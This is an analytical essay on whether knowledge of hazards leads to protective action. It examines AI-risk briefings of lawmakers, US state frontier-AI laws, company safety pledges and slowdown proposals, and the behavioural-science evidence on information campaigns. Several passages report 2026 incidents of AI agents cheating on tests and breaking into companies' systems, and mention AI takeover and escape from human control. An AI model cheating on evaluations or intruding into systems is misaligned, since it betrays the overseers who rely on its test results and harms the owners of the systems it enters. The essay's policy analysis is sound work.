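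By February 2026, García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement, but these figures don't give a success rate for the briefings, because the campaign had also begun to spread without her. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters started introducing their colleagues, and more constituents wrote to their MPs using the group's email tool.

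The briefings may well have caused many of these signatures, since few lawmakers would have come across the statement otherwise. It is harder to tell how far the briefings changed anyone's mind. The one-in-three figure covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet, and they were probably more curious or more worried than those who never replied. García Martínez is also reporting on her own campaign, and she names two other influences, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

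A comparison group would have helped. ControlAI could have listed 200 MPs, invited a random 100 to a briefing in the spring and the rest in the autumn, and compared what the two groups said in debates over the summer. This comparison might still understate the briefings' effect if briefed MPs influence their colleagues, as the legislators Zelizer briefed seem to have done.

So far, the campaign has mostly produced debates and statements in Parliament. MPs called for a prohibition in debates and articles in December 2025, and members of the House of Lords debated an international moratorium and pressed ministers on it in January 2026. A hundred supporters, spread across the Commons, the Lords and three devolved legislatures, are also far short of the roughly 325 votes a bill needs in the Commons.

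One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about the problem: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up possible next steps much earlier in the conversation. Acting on the risk is harder for a lawmaker than for a householder with radon, who can phone a contractor, because no single lawmaker can control what AI companies build.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

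Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

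These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and none limits how capable a system may be. The penalties are also modest. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and it caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

Expert advice played some part in California's AI legislation, though it is unclear how much. In 2024 the state's legislature passed an AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, which several large AI companies opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. In a report published in June 2025, they recommended that developers be more open, and that September Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener. The academics may have convinced him, or he may have wanted a law the industry could accept and found their report useful in defending one.

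Experts seem to have had more influence when AI was a new subject. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines AI regulation that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Neither party had a settled position, and legislators on both sides deferred to experts who seemed non-partisan, especially academics. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and proposals grew more demanding. The study covers only measures that became law, so it can't show whether experts argued just as well for bills that failed.

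AI incidents came too late to explain most of this legislation. On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of the three state laws cited recent reports of AI agents that had cheated on tests and broken into companies' systems, and called these "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). But the best known of the incidents came to light in July 2026, when California's law was already in force, New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act, and the Illinois bill must have been nearly finished.

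The incidents seem to have changed what the sponsors wanted. Their laws require openness, but in the statement they asked AI companies to agree immediately on a common limit to the pace of development that outsiders could verify. They addressed the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. An incident is also information about a hazard, and it is probably more persuasive than a forecast of the same thing. The ozone hole over Antarctica, for example, alarmed people more than years of predicted ozone loss had.

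Public support for AI safety rules must have made the laws safer to vote for, but lawmakers were still open to industry pressure because AI ranked low among voters' concerns. According to a count García Martínez quotes, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, though many surely worked on other subjects. Investors and companies also planned to spend up to $200 million opposing politicians they considered hostile to AI in the 2026 elections.

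Members of Congress could read the same research as state legislators but had passed no comparable law. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasts two attempts to inform them. In 2023, senators asked technology executives what rules they could accept. For September 2026, Senator Sanders arranged a one-hour briefing by three people from outside the industry, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a researcher who had investigated one of the incidents. They are better messengers, if only because independent experts are scarce. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies that Congress might regulate.

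Better briefings would not remove the other obstacles. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants federal rules that override state laws such as New York's, but that two attempts to do this through Congress had failed by April 2026. Any strict federal bill would also need to survive the president's veto, according to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute that favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a briefing that won over a few more senators would rarely be enough.

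### What the companies did with what they knew

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the statement that García Martínez shows to parliamentarians, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies went on to build much more capable systems. If knowing about a hazard were enough to make people act on it, these leaders should have been the first to act, because they know more about AI than almost anyone and can change what their companies build.

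Amodei had been worried for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that he was working on AI's risks by 2016 and asked himself whether to stay in the field. He concluded that the size of the danger depended on who built AI and how, and that a careful company could make the whole industry safer. This reasoning led to the founding of Anthropic.

He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do so, rivals nearly always take more interest in the practice. One company's caution could plausibly spread this way, but the evidence is his recollection. He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

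AI companies increasingly adopted safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test its systems for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. Meta, whose chief executive had not signed the extinction statement, published its framework in February 2025. The companies whose leaders had publicly acknowledged the risk therefore took this precaution sooner, but they kept building AI systems, as Meta did. Companies can also change their frameworks whenever they like.

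AI companies don't always act on what their employees know either. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that a company's board would stop an AI system if it posed unacceptable risks. But in September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

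OpenAI has also held back without a law requiring it to. In August, the company said it would slow work on its model Astra because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The delay seems to have been short, because *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), which was published in October, includes tests of the model. The slowdown is still an example of a company restraining itself, at least briefly, in response to information about a hazard.

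### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that once AI systems could do AI research themselves, progress might become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they did not ask their employers to stop. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. Five weeks later, the sponsors of the state laws asked the companies to arrange this among themselves.

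ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter followed a serious security incident at OpenAI. In September, after more such news and after an Anthropic employee publicly resigned, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, without waiting for his rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would grant such access too.

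On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord at the White House. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), they agreed that each company should monitor its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and imposes no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

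None of these measures makes anyone slow down. Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, by making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would take the lead. His proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

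### Whether knowledge restrained anyone

On a pessimistic reading of this history, knowing about the risk does not restrain companies unless someone can enforce an agreement between them. To see why, suppose two companies, A and B, lead the industry, and both chief executives agree on the figures below.

| Who slows down | Chance of a catastrophe | What happens to company A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | Keeps its customers |
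| Only A | 8% | Loses most of its customers to B |
| Both | 2% | Keeps its customers, with less growth |

If A slows down alone, it loses most of its business and reduces the risk by two percentage points. If both companies slow down, each loses much less and the risk falls by eight points. A's chief executive could therefore fully understand the danger, refuse to slow down alone, and sincerely want a law that bound both companies. He would slow down without such a law only if someone convinced him that the danger was far greater or gave him a way to check that B was slowing down too.

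More information can make matters worse. If A's chief executive thinks B is careless, he may believe that the risk would rise above 10% if only A slowed down, because B would then build the most powerful system. The more dangerous he thinks AI is, the more he will want to stay ahead. Amodei makes a similar argument about authoritarian states. The argument may be correct, but it is also convenient for AI companies, since each can regard itself as the careful one.

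Acting alone costs more when so much money is at stake. In its prospectus for investors, as Basu describes it, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning apparently doesn't always stop investors from wanting to buy shares.

A more hopeful reading is that knowledge of the risk led to the present proposals, though it took years. Several AI executives voluntarily signed warnings that campaigners now use to persuade lawmakers, whereas tobacco executives spent decades disputing that their product was dangerous. The employees who wrote about competitive pressure understood the problem in the table and asked for a remedy that fits it. If nobody in these companies had worried about AI before 2026, the incidents that summer would probably have led to some bug fixes and better passwords,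 and few people would have had a plan for slowing the whole industry.

Commercial interest could explain some of the proposals instead. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic, and strict rules tend to burden small rivals more than large companies. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national safety rules based on requirements it said it already met, while a political fund financed by its president was spending money to oppose state regulation. But a self-interested proposal can still reduce a hazard. Limits on CFCs worked even though DuPont expected to profit from them.

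The two readings are compatible, and the timing gives some support to both. Amodei understood the risk by 2016 and signed the extinction statement in 2023, but he didn't call for an immediate slowdown until September 2026, amid alarming incidents and public anger. His knowledge may have shaped the request, which the incidents and anger made possible. So far the companies have mostly accepted measures that let them keep their competitive position. A bill with a fixed 90-day waiting period would be a harder test, because each company would have to decide whether to lobby for it.

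## What the cases have in common and what follows for AI risk

AI executives know more about the dangers of AI than almost anyone, but most have kept building it. Many Bangladeshi villagers began walking further for water every day after learning one fact, that their pump's water contained too much arsenic. The table compares these cases with the others. It leaves out the national surveys of scientific knowledge because the researchers gave people no information.

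| Subject of the message | Who gave it | Action open to the recipient | Cost of acting | Outcome measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic in a household's own well | Researchers | Use another well | A longer walk for water | Households that switched | 60% with unsafe wells, 14% with safe ones |
| HIV rates among men of different ages | A charity's project officer | Avoid older partners | Loss of gifts and money | Pregnancies within about a year | Fell from 5.4% to 3.9% |
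| Genetic risk of disease | Researchers and clinicians | Quit smoking, eat better, exercise | Years of effort | Mostly reported behaviour | None detectable on average |
| No link between the MMR vaccine and autism | Researchers, using CDC text | Vaccinate a future child | A visit to the doctor | Stated intention | No rise, and a fall among the least favourable parents |
| An available COVID-19 vaccine | Patients' own health network | Book through a link | A few minutes and a visit | Vaccinations within four weeks | +2.1 points; a video of facts added nothing detectable |
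| Caesium in Cumbrian lambs | Ministry of Agriculture | Hold lambs back | Lost income | Farmers' accounts in interviews | Farmers lost trust but obeyed the ban |
| Climate change (eleven interventions) | Researchers | Support policies; do a dull task to fund trees | Nothing for the first, several minutes for the second | Survey answers and pages finished | Up to +2.6 points of policy support; no extra pages |
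| Smoking and lung cancer | US surgeon general | Quit | Withdrawal and effort | Cigarettes per adult | A brief fall of 4 to 5% |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | Chemists, through the news | Buy a different spray | Less than nothing | CFC releases from sprays | Fell 41% in four years, before the ban |
| Letters that remind people to pay tax | An instructor at a mayors' convention | Send the letters | Paper and postage | Municipalities sending them | About +4 points among invited mayors |
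| What veterans' bills would do | An intern in the legislature | Cosponsor a bill | A signature | Bills cosponsored | Rose from 8.1% to 13.5% |
| A city's own trial of a letter or message | Researchers and city staff | Keep using it | Staff time and a budget line | Adoption two to six years later | 30% of clear successes, 25% of the rest |
| Job losses from AI | An invented politician | Sign a petition | A minute, and one's name in public | Policy preference; willingness to sign | +6.7 points for intervention; no clear effect on willingness |
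| Extinction from AI | Campaigners, in person | Sign a public statement | Some risk to reputation | UK parliamentarians who signed | About one in three, with no comparison group |
| Extinction from AI | AI companies' own experts | Slow down | Customers and investors | Companies' public conduct | Safety frameworks, and a short delay to one model |

The last column mixes different kinds of evidence. The Kenyan lesson and the booking texts had randomised comparison groups, whereas nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have signed the statement without a briefing. The cases are also not a random sample of warnings, because researchers prefer to study messages that did unusually well or badly, and most leaflets that changed nothing were probably never studied.

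### How information compares with other approaches

Albarracín and colleagues grouped meta-analyses by what each programme tried to change, either in people or in their surroundings, and averaged the odds ratios for each target.

| Target in the person | Mean odds ratio | Target in the surroundings | Mean odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | Legal and administrative sanctions | 0.80 |
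| General skills, such as self-control | 1.23 | Trustworthiness of institutions | 1.27 |
| General attitudes | 1.35 | What other people approve of | 1.53 |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | Monitoring and reminders | 1.90 |
| Emotions | 1.60 | What other people do | 2.20 |
| Skills for the particular behaviour | 1.99 | Material incentives | 2.47 |
| Attitudes to the particular behaviour | 2.09 | Social support | 2.53 |
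| Habits | 2.65 | Access | 4.89 |

If 20% of people would act anyway, the effect found for knowledge would raise that share to about 22%, and the effect found for access would raise it to 55%. Albarracín and colleagues conclude that policymakers should help people get past obstacles instead of concentrating on people's knowledge. They still recommend giving basic information to people who are unfamiliar with a behaviour or its purpose, a group that would include a householder who has never heard of radon.

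Critics object to averaging such different studies. *Determinants of behavior and their efficacy as targets of behavioral change interventions*, a post on the newsletter Thinking About Behavior, criticizes the team for having no preregistered plan and not formally rating the quality of the meta-analyses it used. The post also suggests that knowledge may matter more for simple, one-off actions than for habits, a difference that an overall average would hide. The evidence on fear appeals and genetic risk makes this difference plausible.

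Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, argue that some averages are meaningless. Their example is a meta-analysis of 447 effects of nudges. In one of its studies, a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more, an enormous effect of 3.08 standard deviations. The scientist who ran that study told Simonsohn and his colleagues that it had not involved a nudge. In another study, people chose dinner from an imaginary menu, and listing the vegetarian dishes in a separate section made them somewhat less popular (−0.24). The average of the two effects is 1.42, which would not help a restaurant owner decide how to lay out a menu.

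*A Review of Determinants of Behavior and their Efficacy*, an earlier manuscript of the ranking, includes that same meta-analysis among its ten inputs for access. Six of the ten concern which food is on offer, how near it is or where it stands. Someone who eats fewer biscuits because the bowl is across the room has little in common with a householder who can't afford a contractor. Between the manuscript and the published version, the mean for access rose from 2.99 to 4.89 and the mean for trustworthiness fell from 2.12 to 1.27. In both versions, knowledge came last among the personal targets and access came first among the social ones, so the two ends of the ranking look more reliable than the order in between.

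The knowledge category is also narrower than its name suggests. In the manuscript, it covers school programmes, training for food handlers, climate education, energy labels on food, and facts and corrections about vaccines. None of these resembles a test of somebody's own well. The manuscript puts feedback about genetic risk under emotions, and information about the outcomes of a behaviour under behavioural attitudes, where one analysis of advance planning found an odds ratio of 2.06.

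Legal sanctions have the lowest published mean (0.80), but it rests on very little evidence. Taken literally, it would mean that penalties make people behave slightly worse, which is hard to believe after smoking bans and the end of CFC sprays. In the manuscript, only two inputs on sanctions passed the team's check for publication bias, one on programmes against gun violence (1.67) and one on penalties meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour (0.80). Neither concerns tobacco. The published mean matches the second input, so it may come from that input alone.

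How interventions are classified matters here too. Albarracín and colleagues count alcohol taxes as a form of access, with an odds ratio of 5.92, and a cigarette tax would presumably belong in the same category. Penalties also work differently from the laws that had the most effect in the ozone case. The spray ban restricted manufacturers instead of threatening shoppers with fines, and the old cans disappeared from the shops.

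Albarracín (2025), in *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors*, reuses the ranking but acknowledges that its estimates are not always independent. She advises using them only for comparison, since real programmes vary. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a nudge will work, fail or do harm in a new setting. The ranking is decent evidence that general education usually changes behaviour little, but it is a poor guide to how a specific fact will affect a specific audience.

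### Six conditions for acting on information

The cases suggest six conditions that might separate useful information from useless: the fact is new to the recipient, it bears on a choice she faces, she can afford an effective action, she trusts the messenger, she has the power to decide, and acting serves her interests. The table gives a rough judgement of which conditions held in eight of the cases.

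| Case | New | Own options | Affordable action | Trusted messenger | Power to decide | Own interests | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe wells | Yes | Yes | If a safe well was near | Probably | Yes | Yes | Most households switched |
| Partners' ages in Kenya | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably | Partly | Yes | Fewer pregnancies |
| Shoppers and CFC sprays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Only over their own shopping | Yes | A large fall |
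| Brazilian mayors | Often | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | A small rise |
| Genetic risk | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No detectable change |
| Smokers in 1964 | Partly | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | A small, brief fall |
| MMR correction | Partly | Yes | Yes | Varied | Yes | Yes | No rise in intentions |
| Successful trials in US cities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | 30% adopted |

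Information can correct someone's ignorance only if it is new, so another leaflet about texting while driving would achieve little. But a message can also work as a reminder. Pictures on cigarette packets gave smokers almost no new information, yet more of them stopped smoking for at least a week. New information also doesn't necessarily change what people do, as the genetic tests show.

The Kenyan trial best supports the idea that a fact should bear on the recipient's own options. The official curriculum and the 40-minute lesson covered the same disease, but only the lesson gave girls a reason to choose one partner over another. Energy labels on food are a counterexample. They help a diner choose between two dishes on the same menu, yet their odds ratio is only 1.08 in the manuscript of the ranking. Perhaps most diners can already guess which dish has more calories, or they prefer the higher-calorie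 dish anyway.

Inconvenience deters people, though they will put up with a good deal of it. Households in Araihazar were less likely to switch when the nearest safe well was far away, but those who did switch spent fifteen times as long fetching water as before. A subsidy helps when price is the obstacle, but making something free doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Families abandoned free arsenic filters, and a reminder that offered a free ride to the pharmacy worked no better than a plain one.

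Distrust can prevent a message from working, but trust alone doesn't give people a reason to act. People who volunteered for genetic tests presumably trusted the clinic and still didn't exercise more. Trust seems to matter most when the facts are in dispute, as when American regulators rejected a ban on CFC sprays and then accepted one after the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. In Cumbria, farmers held back their lambs even after their trust collapsed, because the law required it.

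A mayor can order reminder letters by herself, but a state legislator needs dozens of colleagues to pass a bill. That probably helps explain why briefings produced signatures more readily than laws. The shoppers who gave up CFC sprays had no such power, since none of them could save the ozone layer alone. They switched anyway, perhaps because switching required no sacrifice, so power may matter mainly when the action does require one.

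Self-interest is the hardest of the six conditions to test. A smoker has an interest in living longer and also in having the next cigarette, so anyone who already knows whether he quit can pick the interest that explains it. The condition is useful only if someone states the interest in advance, as one could have done with the price DuPont expected for its CFC substitutes.

The American cities fit the list least well, because they met nearly every condition and still dropped most of the messages that had worked. An established routine for sending the message may therefore belong on the list as a seventh condition, at least for organisations.

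The cases support any such list only weakly. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, but there are only about fifteen cases, and the conditions come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. Other lists would fit nearly as well. A fair test would be to record which conditions hold for each of the next twenty public warnings before anyone knows the outcome, then check whether the conditions predict which warnings people act on.

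### Citizens, lawmakers and AI companies

Most citizens already worry about AI, so they learn little from a general warning. More specific facts, such as how a system might escape human control, are new to many people but rarely bear on a choice they face. Writing to a representative or joining a march takes little effort, but each act has a tiny chance of changing a law, and people who stay at home would benefit from a good law as much as those who marched. Better information should therefore change citizens' policy preferences more than their behaviour. Information about a proposed data centre is more likely to change behaviour, because a few dozen neighbours can sway a council.

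Lawmakers are a more promising audience for information about AI risk, because many of them know little about AI and they can act on what they learn by voting for a bill. Signing a statement carries little political risk, but if they vote for strict limits, the industry can spend heavily against them at the next election and few voters would reward them. Nor can any lawmaker pass a bill alone. The cases suggest that briefings will produce statements, cosponsorships and disclosure rules fairly readily, but costly restrictions only rarely. This is roughly what has happened in Britain and the United States so far.

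The leading AI companies already know about the general danger. They have the power to slow their own work, and they employ trusted experts. They lack an affordable way to slow down, since a company that does so alone may lose its customers to a rival. Another essay on extinction would not change that, but evidence that a cheap safety measure works might, as might proof that a rival has slowed down. As OpenAI's brief delay of Astra suggests, news of a fault in a company's own product can also matter, because it gives the company something specific to fix.

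### How much to expect from better understanding

There is a good argument that a campaign that only improves people's understanding of AI risk will produce little protective action. Programmes that teach people about a subject change behaviour less, on average, than most other kinds of programme. When a message strengthens people's intentions, their behaviour usually changes less than their intentions do. The public was worried about AI before most campaigns reached it, and the people who understood the risk best kept building AI. The conditions that helped villagers in Araihazar are also mostly missing for AI.

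Most of this evidence comes from health, so the size of any effect on political behaviour is uncertain. The averages also come from giving a bit more information to people who already knew something, so they don't show what would have happened if nobody had known anything. Without some knowledge of AI risk, there would have been no campaigners to brief Parliament and no state laws to weaken or strengthen.

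A more specific objection is that few people decide what happens with AI, so an average across millions of patients or shoppers may be the wrong guide. American regulators first rejected the ban on CFC sprays by three votes to two, so one changed vote would have reversed the result. If a briefing has an independent 5% chance of changing each of ten officials' decisions, the chance that it changes at least one is about 40%. Such a briefing could be well worth an afternoon if the vote is close, but almost worthless if the vote is nine to one.

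This is a good reason to brief officials individually, but it doesn't show that the information deficit model is correct. The few people who make decisions about AI also face the most pressure from competitors, donors and lobbyists, and several have known about the risk for years.

Information can also show people which action works, and its record there is more encouraging. A well test warns a family of danger, and the tests on the neighbours' wells show them where to go instead. The parliamentarian who feared going home "very aware" without knowing what to do had the warning but lacked the remedy. Research on how to verify a slowdown, or on which safety tests catch dangerous behaviour, could make action easier. Advocates with an hour to brief a minister might spend ten minutes on the danger and fifty on what a bill should contain.

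Small average effects can matter too. Suppose that 1% of 10 million people, or 100,000, would write to their representative about AI anyway. An odds ratio of 1.11 would raise the share to about 1.109%, adding roughly 11,000 writers. If they were spread evenly over the 650 constituencies of the British House of Commons, each MP would get about 17 extra letters, which an MP who had received only a few on the subject might well notice.

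The arithmetic assumes that the information reaches all 10 million people. If it reached a fifth of them, it would add about 2,200 writers, or three or four per MP. The arithmetic also relies on an average from school programmes and vaccine leaflets. The same crude method gives about 88,000 extra writers using the average for reminders (1.90) and about 371,000 using the average for access (4.89). These figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that a campaign with a fixed budget should at least compare the value of explaining AI risk again with the value of providing a form that finds the right MP and drafts the letter.

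Cheap programmes can be worthwhile even if they rarely work. In health, Albarracín reports that programmes for every target with cost data, including knowledge, cost less than $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in good health), a common limit for good value in American medicine. No comparable figure exists for AI risk, because nobody can count the catastrophes that an information programme prevented.

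The manuscript of the ranking contains another argument for patience. In research on religion, people's general attitudes correlated only weakly with any single religious act, such as going to a service (0.12 to 0.15), but strongly with the sum of many such acts (0.61 to 0.71). Someone who understands AI risk better might likewise ignore a petition but vote a little differently, turn down a job and raise the subject with a cousin who works in government. A trial that counted only signatures would miss these other effects. But the correlations don't show that changing a person's attitude would change her behavior overall.

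### Tools for better public reasoning

Some researchers hope to use AI to improve people's understanding of AI. They call this "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how people form beliefs and judge evidence. *What's important in "AI for epistemics"?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, makes the boldest claim for it: if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of AI takeover, "my subjective probability of AI takeover would more than halve". (Beliefs are well calibrated if things people call 10% likely happen about one time in ten.) The reasoning is that nearly all powerful people want to avoid a takeover, but many underestimate the risk.

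The history of protecting the ozone layer gives some support for this. A comparison of costs and benefits helped settle the American government's position, and a few officials with a good analysis and an affordable remedy changed the country's policy.

But the claim presupposes accurate beliefs, and inaccurate beliefs are hard to correct. Telling people what climate scientists agree on barely changed their beliefs about climate change. AI models may do better, since conversations with one model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. However, chatbots did no better than ordinary health material with parents hesitant about the HPV vaccine.

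Accurate beliefs are worth having, but they might also not be enough to produce more protective action. In the invented example of two leading AI companies, both chief executives agreed on every figure, and neither would slow down alone. Better calibration wouldn't always make people more worried, either. The audience at the Harvard lecture thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than the typical AI researcher did in 2023. If the researchers are closer to the truth, a tool that corrected the audience would make it less worried.

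Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes a broader proposal that fits the evidence better. It pairs tools for reasoning with tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation to help companies and countries work towards shared goals. If such a tool helped two rivals agree on a slowdown that each could verify, it would change what they could do without falling behind, as well as what they believed. The rivals would still have to accept the result, and poor negotiation is rarely the only obstacle to an agreement.

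Defenders of the approach also have doubts. In the discussion of *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, one participant suspects that the best version would have to give people some direct influence and power, not just aids to reasoning. The experience of citizens and junior legislators supports this. According to another comment, the approach fails if AI advances very fast, and the internet did much less for sensible collective decisions than one might have expected in 1980.

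Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* is more optimistic about timing, arguing that automated research could deliver strong reasoning tools sooner. The advice would then arrive earlier, but the institutions that have to act on it might not move any faster. Thirteen years passed between the first paper on CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and most of that time went on disputes, commercial calculations and negotiations that better explanations could only partly have shortened.

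*Good AI epistemics as an offramp* expresses the hope that AI systems will warn decision-makers before a dangerous acceleration of AI research, but notes that developers have an incentive to train any concerns about AI development out of their systems. The worry is reasonable, since tobacco companies paid for research to keep the link between smoking and cancer in dispute. Lawmakers would be wise to seek independent tests of such a system before relying on its advice about the company that made it.

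Researchers could find out fairly soon whether these tools change decisions. They could give some legislative offices an assistant that explains AI risk, others one that also drafts amendments and finds colleagues likely to support them, and the rest neither. After a year, they would count amendments and votes instead of asking staff what they had learned. The difference between the first two groups would measure how much practical help adds to an explanation.
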